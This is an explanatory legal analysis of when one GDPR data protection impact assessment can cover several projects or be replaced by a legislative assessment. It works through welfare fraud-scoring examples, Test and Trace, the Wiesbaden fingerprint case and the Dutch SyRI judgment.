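A shared technology is not enough to show that one assessment can cover several projects, as a Dutch case about traffic lights illustrates. "Intelligent" traffic lights exchange data with phones and vehicles, including location, speed and whether a driver wants to turn, and the connected apps can record whole journeys. In a 2024 letter to the infrastructure minister, *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that one municipality could not properly answer basic questions about its lights, including which personal data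 it collected, why it needed them, who processed them and who the controller was. The regulator strongly suspected the same problem elsewhere.

The letter supports work at both levels. The chain may run from vehicle and app makers, through the lights' manufacturers and the managers of technical standards, to the road authorities. A small municipality would struggle to map it alone, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the minister to examine the chain and discuss it with other road authorities. But a national map would not have shown the municipality what data its own lights were collecting.

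### Where one processing operation ends

Before a controller can compare two operations, it has to decide where each begins and ends. The definition of processing gives little help because it covers both a single operation, such as reading a file, and a "set of operations", such as running an entire recruitment department.

The EDPB's template adds to the difficulty by using inconsistent terms. A response to its 2026 public consultation pointed out that the form uses "processing activity" where the controller explains why it needs a DPIA, but "the processing" where the controller then has to describe it. Article 35 and the 2017 guidelines mostly use "processing operations". "Processing activity" is mainly a term for the Article 30 record, where one entry often combines many operations.

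The response gave the example of a supermarket chain that lists recruitment as one activity. The chain buys an AI tool that proposes a salary for each successful candidate, based on the candidate's experience and current pay, the pay of future colleagues and the labour market. One privacy officer wants the DPIA to cover the tool, the origin of its inputs and the use of its output. Another wants it to cover all of recruitment, including application forms, emails and manual CV review. The respondents asked the EDPB to say which officer is right.

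The explainer supports both readings. Controllers are to take the name of the processing from that record, which suggests that the DPIA should cover the whole activity. But they are also to state what they have left out of the DPIA and why, which would make little sense if it always had to cover the whole activity. The best reading is probably that the DPIA should briefly describe all of recruitment, then fully assess the salary tool, everything that feeds into it and everything that depends on it. The full assessment would then include the application form's question about current pay, as it should, because a woman whose last employer underpaid her might get a lower offer as a result.

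Whether the projects in a programme look similar can depend on how the processing operation is defined. If the 30 cities define it as "running the scoring software", they will all look identical, because that definition leaves out the investigations. Defining it as "administering welfare" would bring in dozens of differences unrelated to the scores. The operation should cover everything from the source of the data to the last decision that relies on the score. Otherwise a controller can make its projects look similar by leaving out the stage at which people are harmed.

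### Sorting what is common from what varies

No authority prescribes a procedure for choosing between one DPIA and several. The procedure below is an inference from Article 35 and the regulators' advice.

1. Describe one project completely, from its data sources to the decisions that rely on the results.
2. List what the other projects have in common with it, such as the software, the legal basis, the supplier and the security of the central servers.
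3. List what varies. For a scoring system, check at least the data sources, the population, the threshold, the use of the output and the local safeguards.
4. Ask whether each difference could change the likelihood or severity of harm, the case for doing the processing at all, or the measures that it needs.
5. Choose the scope, and record the reasons in the DPIA.

Data sources can vary between cities even when every city uses the same kinds of file. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025), which requested impact assessments and bias analyses of algorithms from ten municipalities, warns about outdated records. If someone's savings were once too high for a benefit and have since fallen, an algorithm using the old figure will wrongly treat that person as ineligible. This risk is lower in a city that updates its files every week than in one that updates them every year, but a national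 description of the dataset would be the same for both.

The population matters because people differ in how likely they are to have committed fraud and in how badly an investigation would affect them. The city acts on scores above the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The city can use the output for anything from requesting a missing document to suspending payments immediately. Local safeguards include a second look at each flagged file and a quick way to contest a mistake.

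| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One DPIA | No difference affects the risk, the justification or the measures | One city rescores its recipients every quarter with the same model, data and follow-up |
| Common DPIA with a supplement for each project | The technology, purpose and type of decision are the same, but local facts affect the risk | 30 cities use the same model to select people for home visits |
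| Separate DPIAs | The purpose, the data or the consequences differ substantially | One city selects people for visits, another suspends payments automatically, a third predicts who needs debt advice |

The example of one DPIA also applies to future rounds, so the city need not start a new one every quarter, though it has to review the DPIA if the risk changes. Where separate DPIAs are necessary, the cities can still use the same technical description of the software in each.

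These choices do not all have the same authority. The Article 29 Working Party expressly accepts one DPIA for similar operations, and separate DPIAs for operations that are not similar follow from Article 35(1). The common DPIA with supplements and the list of five things that vary are both inferences. The Working Party's closest guidance to the common DPIA is its advice on technology products, under which a controller may use the manufacturer's DPIA to inform its own but must still assess its specific use of the product.

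Together, the supplement and the common part must therefore give a complete assessment of the city's project under Article 35(7), including necessity and proportionality. The city must also seek its own data protection officer's advice, and someone with authority there should decide whether to go ahead. The common part should state its assumptions, for example that no payment stops before a caseworker has heard the recipient. A city that cannot meet an assumption then knows it has to reassess that point or write its own DPIA.

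The common part and each city's supplement also need to stay together, because KCBR wants a finished DPIA to be readable on its own, with any document the reader needs attached as an annex. KCBR also advises that a ministry hiring a processor through a tender should do the DPIA first, so that the results can shape the request for offers. The 30 cities should therefore finish the common part before they buy the software. Each city can write its supplement later, but must have it ready before it starts to process any data for the project, including for a pilot.

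The Hague divides the work more simply. The Gemeente Den Haag's *DPIA template voor de inzet van drones* (2025) specifies which roles must take part in any DPIA of drone use, including the process owner, a privacy officer and an information security officer, and lists the national regulator's drone guidance among the documents to consult. Staff fill in the rest for the particular use. A template like this saves effort and makes it harder to forget a step. It also contains fewer conclusions than a common DPIA, so less can go wrong when circumstances differ.

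### The same model in two districts

A calculation shows why the local part matters. Suppose a fraud model catches 70% of people who commit fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. Two districts use it, each with 20,000 welfare recipients. In district A, 2% of recipients commit fraud, compared with 0.5% in district B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20,000 | 20,000 |
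| People who commit fraud | 400 | 100 |
| Fraudulent recipients flagged (70%) | 280 | 70 |
| Honest recipients flagged (5%) | 980 | 995 |
| All recipients flagged | 1,260 | 1,065 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 22% | Under 7% |
| Honest people flagged for each fraud case found | 3.5 | 14.2 |

The model has the same error rates in both districts, and an honest person has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in either. But district B investigates 995 honest people to find 70 cases of fraud, while district A finds four times as many cases and investigates about the same number of honest people. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct in A, and home visits might be proportionate there but disproportionate in B.

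Investigators also face a different danger in each district. In district B, more than 93 of every 100 flagged people are honest, so an investigator who treats a flag as strong evidence will nearly always be wrong. If B suspended payments as soon as the model flagged someone, it would stop paying 995 honest people.

If p is the share of recipients who commit fraud, precision is 0.70p ÷ (0.70p + 0.05(1 − p)). Most of the model's flags are therefore correct only where p is above about 6.7%, or one recipient in 15. A common DPIA could include the formula and the model's error rates, and each supplement could add the local fraud rate. Precision for the two districts combined is 15%, which matches neither district's precision and is more than twice B's. A ministry that assessed the programme on the combined figure would overstate how well the model works in B.

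Comparing the model with random checks can also mislead. If district A checked 1,260 people at random, it would expect to find about 25 cases of fraud, and the model finds 11 times as many. In district B, 1,065 random checks would find about five cases, and the model finds 13 times as many. The model's advantage over chance is larger in district B, where its flags are less reliable. A programme could truthfully advertise the larger figure even though most of the people it investigates in that district are innocent.

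District B could raise the threshold. Suppose the model then still catches half the fraud but flags only 1% of honest recipients. It would flag 50 people who commit fraud and 199 who do not, and precision would rise to 20%. B would miss 20 more cases of fraud and spare 796 honest people an investigation. B could also ask flagged people for a document before it sends anyone to their home. A national DPIA that fixed one threshold for all districts would have ruled out the higher threshold without any assessment of it.

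The calculation assumes that the error rates carry over from one district to the other, which is optimistic. If old records in district B raised the share of honest people flagged from 5% to 8%, their number would rise from 995 to 1,592, and precision would fall to about 4%. District B can find out its actual error rates only by testing the model on its own files.

Projects whose fraud rates differ slightly can still be similar, because Article 35(1) does not require identical operations. Recital 92 therefore remains useful even if a larger difference requires more work. If one district had a fraud rate of 2% and another 1.9%, precision would be 22% and 21%, and the same threshold and safeguards would suit both. District B needs more work because its fraud rate could change the decision.

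### What a programme-level assessment adds

Despite the fraud example, having every city work alone would waste effort and miss some of the risk. If a full DPIA takes 150 hours, 30 separate ones would take 4,500 hours, much of it spent describing the same software. A common DPIA of 400 hours with 30 supplements of 30 hours each would take 1,300 hours. The common part could also be better than anything a small city would write, since the cities could jointly pay for a statistician and a security specialist, and would have more power together to demand information from the supplier.

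The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Sectorbeeld overheid* (2024) reported that the DPIAs it requests from public bodies are regularly of poor quality. Some lack required elements, and some explain some aspects less accurately or clearly than others. A good common part would give all 30 cities the same account of the model and the same minimum safeguards, but it would also copy any mistake to all of them. That is a reason to have someone outside the project test it before the cities adopt it.

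Pooling also helps with measurement. A town that flags 40 people a year cannot tell whether the model treats single mothers unfairly, because an apparent pattern in so few cases could be chance. If 30 such towns compared results using a common method, they would have 1,200 cases a year and be much more likely to notice a real pattern. They would need a lawful way to do this, preferably without collecting everyone's files in one place.

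Some harms also accumulate across projects. Suppose a city checks the same honest resident for benefit fraud, housing fraud, unpaid local tax and misuse of a parking permit, and each model has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, but four separate DPIAs would each record only 5%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one outdated address could cause errors in all four models. Fewer residents would then receive a wrong flag, but some would receive several and might spend months correcting the same mistake with different departments.

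These four projects have different purposes, so a single DPIA could not replace the four separate ones under the similarity rule. The city could add a programme-level assessment covering only their combined effect. This could lead it to limit how many times a year it investigates the same household, or to require each department to pass corrections on to the others.

### NHS Test and Trace

NHS Test and Trace, England's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, is an example of a controller assessing the parts of a programme and neglecting the whole. It launched on 28 May 2020. It tested people for the virus, contacted those who tested positive and traced the people they had met. According to the UK Health Security Agency's privacy notice *Test and Trace*, the Department of Health and Social Care was the controller for the programme's three main parts. These parts formed a chain of different operations,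 so the question of whether one DPIA could cover similar projects did not arise.

The Open Rights Group began asking for the programme's DPIA within days of the launch and threatened legal action in July. According to Privacy International's *UK Test and Trace system accused of breaching privacy*, the department's lawyers first replied that DPIAs existed for testing and for the contact-tracing advisory service. Later that month the government conceded that the programme had needed a DPIA and still needed one, and said that officials were finalising it. Local Government Lawyer's *Government admits failure to carry out Data Protection Impact Assessment* quotes the government's letter, which refers to "existing DPIAs on parts of the Programme".

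The campaigners went further in the Open Rights Group's *Government admits Test and Trace unlawful*, where their lawyer Ravi Naik said that "no impact assessment has been conducted for Test and Trace". That was correct for the programme as a whole, but it leaves out the DPIAs that covered parts of it. The regulator confirmed that it had received one for parts of the system, according to IT Pro's *UK gov admits Track and Trace scheme 'breaches GDPR'*. The phone app also had its own DPIA, which the Department of Health and Social Care published for the app's August trial as *The NHS COVID-19 app* (2020).

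In its defence, the government said that it had built the programme with unprecedented urgency and that the absence of a DPIA "for every aspect" did not mean it had neglected data protection. A spokesman also told ITV News that there was "no evidence" of unlawful use of the data (*Test and Trace programme ‘breaks data protection law’, government admits*, 2020). Even if both statements are true, the breach remains, because Article 35 requires the DPIA before processing starts, whether or not anyone later misuses the data. It has no exception for emergencies.

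The department could probably have satisfied Article 35 with a set of linked DPIAs rather than one very large document, if together they had covered every high-risk operation and the transfers between them. At launch, it had no assessment that considered the parts together.

Several of the problems that emerged were ones that a DPIA of a single part of the programme can easily miss. The government had planned to keep data for 20 years but, according to Naik, could not justify this when asked, so it reduced the period to eight. The programme also depended on many suppliers, and the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020) counted 407 contracts worth £7 billion. The Times reported in July that contact tracers had shared patients' details in WhatsApp and Facebook groups. A DPIA might not have stopped them, but it would have been the natural place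 to ask how dozens of contractors would train and supervise their staff.

The ICO's later audit, to which the department agreed, focused on governance, accountability and supplier relations, which all concern the programme as a whole. Its recommendations included further processes for privacy risk assessment, according to UKAuthority's *UKHSA follows ICO lead on data protection in Test and Trace*. The Open Rights Group (2023) later criticised Test and Trace and two other pandemic health programmes for "missing and late" DPIAs.

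When someone eventually requested the DPIA of the whole programme under freedom-of-information law, the department refused because the document concerned the making of government policy. The ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care (Central government)* (2021) upheld the refusal in October 2021, so the requester could not check whether the DPIA covered the connections between testing, tracing and the app.

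## When an assessment of the law can replace an assessment of the project

Governments often assess a bill before parliament votes on it. If parliament then passes a law under which cities score their welfare recipients, a city might argue that it needs no DPIA because the state has already assessed the scheme. Article 35(10) sometimes allows this. As adopted in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official title, the paragraph sets four conditions, and the controller has to meet all of them:

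1. The processing relies on Article 6(1)(c) or (e), and has its legal basis in EU law or in the law of the controller's own member state.
2. That law regulates the specific processing operation or set of operations.
3. A DPIA already formed part of a general impact assessment when the legislature adopted the law.
4. The member state does not require another DPIA before the processing starts.

Whether a city can rely on the DPIA for a law depends heavily on how the law is drafted. Suppose the government attached a DPIA to each of two imaginary bills. The Income Check Act requires every city to compare each benefit recipient's declared income with the tax agency's figure once a month. If the two differ by more than €100, the city sends a letter asking for an explanation, and a caseworker must read the answer before changing any payment. The city deletes the results after six months. The Fraud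 Signals Act lets cities combine whatever data they need to prevent benefit fraud, and lets them score recipients with a risk model that the ministry will approve later. A city could probably rely on the DPIA for the Income Check Act, but not on the one for the Fraud Signals Act.

### A legal obligation or a public task

Article 6(1)(c) covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and Article 6(1)(e) covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority. To show that one of these applies, a city should cite the exact provision and explain why the processing is necessary for the obligation or task.

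Private companies can use the exception too. A bank that checks its customers for money laundering to comply with a legal obligation could rely on a legislative assessment if it met the other three conditions. A lender that scores applicants for its own commercial reasons could not use the exception, because its legal basis is a contract, consent or its legitimate interests.

An AI project tends to fail this condition when it expands beyond what the original law covers. Suppose a city operating under the Income Check Act adds a model that predicts who will misreport income next year. The Act does not oblige the city to make predictions. The city might argue that they serve its general task of administering welfare, but its legal basis would then be the older welfare statute. The Article 35(10) exemption requires a DPIA carried out as part of adopting "that legal basis", so the DPIA for the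 Income Check Act would not exempt the predictions.

### How specific the law must be

A law can be detailed enough to make processing lawful and still be too general for Article 35(10). Recital 45 says that the GDPR does not require a separate law for each processing operation, and that one law may support several. Under Article 6(3), such a law may, but need not, specify details such as the types of data, the people concerned, the recipients, the storage periods and the processing procedures. But Article 35(10) applies only if the law regulates the specific operation.

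The best evidence is a comparison of the system with the statute, showing which provision determines each feature that affects the risk.

| Feature | Income Check Act | Fraud Signals Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Declared income and the tax agency's figure | Each city chooses |
| Indicators | A difference of more than €100 | The supplier derives them from past fraud cases |
| Number of people flagged | Follows from the €100 rule | Depends on a threshold set later |
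| Consequence | A letter, then review by a caseworker | Each city chooses |
| Storage | Six months | As long as necessary |

The GDPR does not define how specific the law must be. One workable test, inferred from the purpose of a DPIA, is whether two cities could both obey the law and still expose people to very different risks. Under the Fraud Signals Act, one city could use three indicators and send letters, while another used 60 and suspended payments. The government could not have assessed either system when it drafted the bill, because neither existed. Under the Income Check Act, cities could still differ in the quality of their records or the security of their servers, but they would all do much the same thing to the same kinds of people.

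Trained models make this condition especially hard to meet. Parliament could list the variables that a model may use, but training determines the weight of each variable, and the weights can change whenever the supplier retrains the model. Suppose a country has 600,000 recipients, of whom 2% commit fraud, and the government's DPIA assumed that a model would wrongly flag 1% of the honest recipients, or 5,880 people. If the ministry later approves a model that wrongly flags 5% of them, 29,400 honest people would face an investigation under the same law.

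A decree can supply detail that the statute lacks. Under Recital 41, a legal basis need not be an act of parliament, but it should be clear, precise and foreseeable in its application to the people it affects. If the minister sets the data sources, indicators and threshold by decree, the statute and the decree together may regulate the specific operation. The government would then need to have assessed the decree as well, because a DPIA made for the statute alone would cover none of those choices. A supplier contract, a software setting or the minutes of a steering committee cannot take the place of a decree, since none of them is law.

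Sometimes a law regulates only part of a project. For instance, it might specify exactly which files a city may link without mentioning the scores the city computes from them. The city could then argue that the exception covers the linking and do its own DPIA for the scoring. That DPIA should still describe the linking, because a linking error can raise someone's score.

### What counts as an assessment of the law

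A general impact assessment is a government's analysis of a bill's expected effects, such as its costs and the paperwork it creates. Article 35(10) applies only if a DPIA was part of that analysis. A city that wants to rely on Article 35(10) should get a copy of the DPIA and check its date and which version of the bill it covers. If the ministry cannot produce the DPIA or will not release it, the city cannot show that it meets this condition.

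The safer reading of Article 35(10) is that a legislative assessment must still contain everything in paragraph 7, which sets the minimum content of a DPIA. A paragraph in the explanatory notes saying that the bill respects privacy is not a DPIA. A government could argue that a legislative assessment may be shorter because Article 35(10) makes paragraph 7 inapplicable, but the GDPR has no other description of what a DPIA contains. If any discussion of privacy were enough, a few sentences in the notes to a bill could remove the duty to carry out a DPIA for every city in the country.

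Governments may try to stretch the exception. The Austrian Parliament's *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung zu § 10 Abs. 1 Z 1 FOG*, an 11-page DPIA annexed to a bill on research organisations, covers the processing of applications for research funding. It opens with the claim that Recital 92 and Article 35(10) allow a DPIA at an abstract level. Neither provision refers to abstract assessments. Recital 92 allows a DPIA to cover more than one project, and Article 35(10) applies only where a law regulates the specific operation. The annex is narrower than its opening claim, because it deals with one identifiable activity. Handling funding applications is also fairly predictable, so an early assessment could be useful. The same claim would be much harder to defend for a model that ranked the applicants.

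Parliamentary amendments can also leave the assessment incomplete. If the government assessed a bill that allowed only letters and parliament then added the power to suspend payments, nobody has assessed the most harmful part of the law. The city should compare the assessed bill with the final act and treat any unassessed change that affects the risk as a reason to do its own DPIA.

### National rules on a further assessment

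Even if a project meets the other three conditions, the member state can require another DPIA. According to Recital 93, a state may decide this when it adopts the law on which a public body's tasks are based. A city therefore has to check both the country's general data protection act and the law that authorises the project.

Belgium applies one rule to all such laws. Article 23 of its data protection act of 30 July 2018 requires a detailed DPIA before processing starts, even if a general assessment already exists, according to *Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Belgian law*, a summary by the law firm activeMind.legal. A Belgian city operating under either imaginary law would have to write its own DPIA. This would take the city some time even under the Income Check Act, which leaves it little to decide. But the city would never have to argue about whether the law was specific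 enough, and it could copy whatever is still accurate from the government's assessment.

Bavaria allows more reliance. Article 14 of the state's data protection act, as published in Gesetze Bayern's *BayDSG*, gives public bodies three ways to avoid a DPIA of their own:

- The responsible ministry, or a public body it has authorised, has already assessed the processing operation, and the controller adopts the operation essentially unchanged.
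- A legal provision regulates the specific operation, and an assessment took place during rule-making, unless that provision says otherwise.
- A public body has developed an automated procedure for other public bodies and assessed it, and they adopt the procedure essentially unchanged.

Only the provision on rule-making follows Article 35(10). The other two require no assessment of a law, so they must rely on the rule in Article 35(1) that one DPIA can cover similar operations. Bavaria cannot widen the exception, because Article 35(10) lets a state require more assessments but not fewer.

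The Bavarian provision on ministries refers to the processing operation, not the software. A city that installs the ministry's program but lowers the threshold for an investigation, or connects files that the ministry never considered, has arguably changed the operation even if the code is the same. Under the article, a controller may also omit its DPIA "soweit" ("to the extent that") one of these situations applies, so a city can rely on the ministry's assessment for the parts it has not changed and assess the rest itself.

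Other German states considered similar rules. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, a presentation for the data protection authority of Rhineland-Palatinate quoted a draft state law under which a ministry's DPIA could replace the controller's (Smolle, 2018, *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung*). The same slide set out Article 35(10) and Recital 92 together. The two provisions have different requirements, although grouping them is understandable because both can save a public body work. A ministry's DPIA of a shared platform does not count as a legislative assessment just because a ministry wrote it.

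A Belgian city would therefore need its own DPIA under either Act. A Bavarian city would need one under the Fraud Signals Act but might not need one under the Income Check Act.

### Consulting the regulator on a draft law

Article 36(4) requires member states to consult their data protection authority while they prepare legislation that relates to the processing of personal data. The duty covers bills for the national parliament and regulatory measures based on them. It is separate from prior consultation under Article 36(1), in which a controller consults the authority about its own project.

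The equivalent duty at EU level is in Article 42 of Regulation 2018/1725, which requires the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) to be consulted on proposals that affect people's rights in relation to their personal data. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) gives the Commission, Parliament and Council practical advice on drafting such laws, and notes that any measure involving personal data must comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

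Consulting the authority does not replace a DPIA. The authority comments on a draft that someone else has written, and the government may reject its advice. An authority could approve the Fraud Signals Act in principle without knowing which model a city will buy. Its opinion can still help the city judge whether the law regulates the specific operation. If the authority complained that the bill did not specify the indicators, the city can hardly claim that it does.

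If the minister later sets the indicators by decree, Article 36(4) applies again, and the authority can comment on them. But if the supplier chooses the indicators while building the model, there is no draft measure to send to the authority. The city's own DPIA may then be the only step before launch that requires anyone to examine that choice.

### Reviewing the assessment before launch

In its 2017 DPIA guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party accepts the exception for legislation but qualifies it in a footnote. It expects a DPIA made during the drafting of a law to be "likely to require a review before entry into operations", because the adopted law may differ from the proposal in ways that affect privacy, and there may not have been enough technical detail about the actual processing when parliament adopted it. The Working Party adds that in such cases a specific DPIA may still be necessary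 before the processing starts.

The footnote is easy to reconcile with Article 35(10), even though the article does not mention a review before launch and regulators' guidance cannot add a condition to it. If parliament changed the proposal substantially, there may be no DPIA of the operation that the law now permits. If nobody knew the technical details, the law probably does not regulate the specific operation, or the assessment did not cover it. In both situations the controller fails one of the article's existing conditions and therefore needs a DPIA.

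The Working Party advises controllers to start a DPIA while some of the processing operations are still unknown, and to repeat individual steps as the design develops, because technical choices can change the likelihood or severity of harm. On this view, an assessment of a bill can be a good first draft, but it is a mistake to treat it as final when the design has only just begun.

A controller that meets all four conditions still has a duty to review under paragraph 11, because Article 35(10) exempts it only from paragraphs 1 to 7. For a city under the Income Check Act, this could mean checking that caseworkers read the answers before they change payments. Paragraph 9, on seeking people's views, also still applies, though it is unclear how a city should follow it without a DPIA of its own.

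A review before launch could be short. The city would compare the final law with the assessed bill, then the real system with the description in the government's DPIA, and record any differences. If none of them affects the risk, the city can use the record to show why it relied on the exception. If the city finds that the supplier has added an indicator or that the tax agency's figures are two years old, it should do a DPIA.

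### The fingerprint case

In *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (C-61/22), decided on 21 March 2024, the Court of Justice considered EU legislation adopted without a DPIA. A 2019 EU regulation required member states to store two fingerprints on every new identity card. A man in Wiesbaden sued after the city refused to issue him a card without them. The local administrative court doubted that the regulation was valid and referred the question to the Court of Justice. *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), a case summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists the three possible grounds for invalidity: the legislature had used the wrong legal basis, infringed Article 35(10) of the GDPR, or violated the Charter rights to private life and data protection.

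The Commission had carried out a general impact assessment for the fingerprint rules and estimated that they would affect 370 million of the EU's 440 million citizens at the time. In 2018 the EDPS had criticised that assessment because it did not appear to support the option the Commission chose, compulsory fingerprints. The EDPS had also noted that fraudulent cards were fairly few, with 38,870 detected between 2013 and 2017, and that the number was falling. The German judges asked whether the regulation complied with an obligation under Article 35(10) to carry out a DPIA.

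Advocate General Laila Medina, who advised the judges, thought that Article 35(1) does not bind the EU legislature and that the GDPR and the identity-card regulation have equal rank, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on her opinion. On this view, a breach of the GDPR's procedure could not invalidate a later regulation.

The Court also rejected the argument about the DPIA, because the identity-card regulation did not process any data itself and only required member states to do so when someone applied for a card. Article 35(1) therefore did not require a DPIA before the legislature adopted the regulation. Since Article 35(10) is an exception to Article 35(1), the legislature could not have infringed it either.

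On the man's other arguments, the Court held that compulsory fingerprints were compatible with the Charter, but declared the regulation invalid because the legislature had based it on the wrong treaty article. To avoid disruption, it kept the rules in effect until a replacement entered into force, or until the end of 2026 at the latest. The administrative court in Wiesbaden rejected the man's claim in December 2024 because the EU judgment bound it, as heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court* reported.

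The Court did not decide how specific a law must be under Article 35(10), what a legislative DPIA must contain, or whether the Commission's impact assessment would have been good enough. It also did not decide whether the authorities that issue identity cards needed a DPIA for taking and temporarily storing the fingerprints. The regulation might well have met the condition on specificity, because it fixed the number of fingerprints, restricted collection to qualified and authorised staff, and contained special rules for children under 12. Few laws on AI systems describe the processing in as much detail.

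The Court's reasoning implies that processing required by law must still be assessed. Article 35 places that duty on the controller, so a legislature that does no DPIA does not breach the article, but the controller then has no legislative assessment to rely on. If parliament had passed the Income Check Act without a DPIA, the Act could still be valid, but each city would have to make sure that a DPIA covered its checks before it began them.

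### Whether cities should rely on parliament's assessment

The best argument for relying on a legislative assessment is that parliament, unlike the city, can decide whether and how to process the data, which is the decision a DPIA is supposed to inform. If the Income Check Act prescribes the files, the €100 rule and the letter, a city must make the comparison and apply that rule, however badly its own DPIA turns out. Members of parliament can reject the comparison or choose a gentler rule, after a public debate in which welfare groups and the opposition have read the assessment. The city's DPIA may never become public. And if 30 cities have no real choices to make, their DPIAs will mostly repeat each other.

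The best argument against letting an assessment of the law replace one of the project is that a government usually assesses a law before the system exists. When parliament votes on the Fraud Signals Act, no one has trained the model, measured its errors or tested it on a city's outdated files. The vote gives the scheme democratic legitimacy, and parliament can decide that catching fraud is worth some wrongful investigations. But parliament cannot weigh 29,400 wrongful investigations if the government's estimate was 5,880.

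A city will have test results that the ministry could not have had when it assessed the bill. This is a better reason for a second DPIA than the ministry's possible bias. The ministry promoting a bill usually writes its assessment and has a reason to play down the risks, but a city that wants to catch fraud has much the same reason when it assesses its own project.

Article 35 requires the assessment before processing starts. Parliament can require an evaluation after two years and amend the law if the model works badly, which would help future recipients but come too late for a family whose benefit stops in the first month. The Dutch state nonetheless relied on a legislative assessment when it defended SyRI in court.

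The argument from democracy is strongest where the law settles the details, and in those cases Article 35(10) already allows the city to rely on the assessment of the law. If someone chooses an AI system's data, indicators or threshold after the law is passed, the city should do its own DPIA. It can take the reasons for fighting fraud and the alternatives parliament rejected from the government's document, and focus its own work on the model, the files and what happens to people with high scores.

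## The SyRI judgment: one assessment of a law, five projects

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), a Dutch fraud-detection system much like one a city might build under the imaginary Fraud Signals Act. Public bodies used SyRI to link their files on a neighbourhood's residents and select people to investigate. The Dutch State said it had carried out a DPIA for the law behind SyRI and did not need one for each project. The court rejected that defence, but on fairly narrow grounds.

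A coalition of civil rights groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the foundation Privacy First, had sued the State in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the English text of the judgment (ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878), contains 119 numbered paragraphs of legal assessment, three of which concern the DPIA.

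### From a request to a risk report

Dutch authorities linked files to find benefit fraud long before any law mentioned SyRI. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised the linking, investigators moved this kind of work into a separate environment known as the "black box", which they used until 2010. Parliament then supplied a legal basis with an act of October 2013, which authorised SyRI from 1 January 2014. A decree of September 2014 set out the procedure. Nobody in either house voted against the act, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

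Each project started when an alliance of at least two public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and the employee insurance agency UWV, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to apply SyRI. The request had to specify the project's aim, the data, the indicators and the risk model. Each body also had to show that the data it supplied were necessary. A national steering group, the LSI, advised the minister, who decided on the request and announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette. The law made the minister the controller for the SyRI processing, so the minister would have been responsible for any DPIA of a project.

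The bodies could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and fines. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". The processing then took four steps:

1. A foundation that handles data for municipalities combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. It compared the coded records with the risk model. Each indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for less probable indicators, and a score below a fixed cut-off produced no hit.
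3. It restored the identities behind the hits and sent their data to the minister.
4. Analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate decided which hits deserved an investigation, and the minister sent risk reports on them to the participating bodies.

The government gave parliament a few examples of indicators. One example was a person who has several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. Suppose the garages were worth four points and the vehicles three. With a cut-off of six, someone would need both to become a hit. With a cut-off of four, the garages alone would be enough. These numbers are invented because the State kept the real ones secret, even from the court, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to the model.

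Because of this secrecy, the court could not establish exactly what SyRI was. The claimants described it as deep learning applied to a dragnet of data. The State said a simple decision tree compared existing records to find discrepancies. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but found that the law left room for deep learning and for new models with new indicators.

Five projects had started since 2015. Two were in Rotterdam, one in the Afrikaander neighbourhood and the other in Bloemhof and Hillesluis. One was in Capelle aan den IJssel, one was in the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem, and the fifth was called G.A.L.O.P. II. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

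A risk report could stay in a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned that it existed. The court held that a report significantly affected that person's private life even if no investigation or penalty followed. The court left open whether a report amounted to an automated decision under Article 22.

### The State's defence and the court's reply

In paragraph 6.103 the court recorded the State's argument that, because it had carried out a DPIA "in the context of the act", it had not done one for each SyRI project and did not have to.

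In paragraph 6.104 the court accepted the State's first point, that Article 35(10) can lift the duty to carry out a DPIA. A legislative assessment can therefore replace a controller's own DPIA in principle, including for a system that profiles people for fraud.

The court did not examine whether the SyRI legislation was specific enough for the exception. Its other findings suggest that the State would have struggled to show that it was. The legislation named categories of data, but it did not disclose the indicators, the type of algorithm or how analysts made the final selection, and it allowed the Inspectorate to adjust the model in response to feedback. Two projects could have followed the same law with different data and indicators. The exception therefore probably did not apply, though this is an inference from the judgment.

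In paragraph 6.105 the court addressed the assessment itself and gave two reasons why it could not accept the defence "without further explanation, which is lacking".

One was the assessment's age. The State had made it before the GDPR entered into force, and the court could not tell from the available information whether it met the GDPR's requirements. Because the State relied on the assessment, the State bore the consequences when the court could not check it. The court did not rule that this assessment was inadequate or that old assessments are worthless.

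The GDPR applied in the case even though the claimants had sued two months before it took effect. A Dutch transitional provision would have kept such cases under the old law, but the court set it aside because an EU regulation takes precedence. The State also pointed out that the civil service had since adopted a DPIA model for the GDPR. A new model can improve later assessments, but it is not evidence of what an earlier assessment contained. The central government's current model, from KCBR, covers projects, regulation and policy. It can be used to assess processing that is already under way, but according to its text, this does not make it lawful to start or finish a DPIA late.

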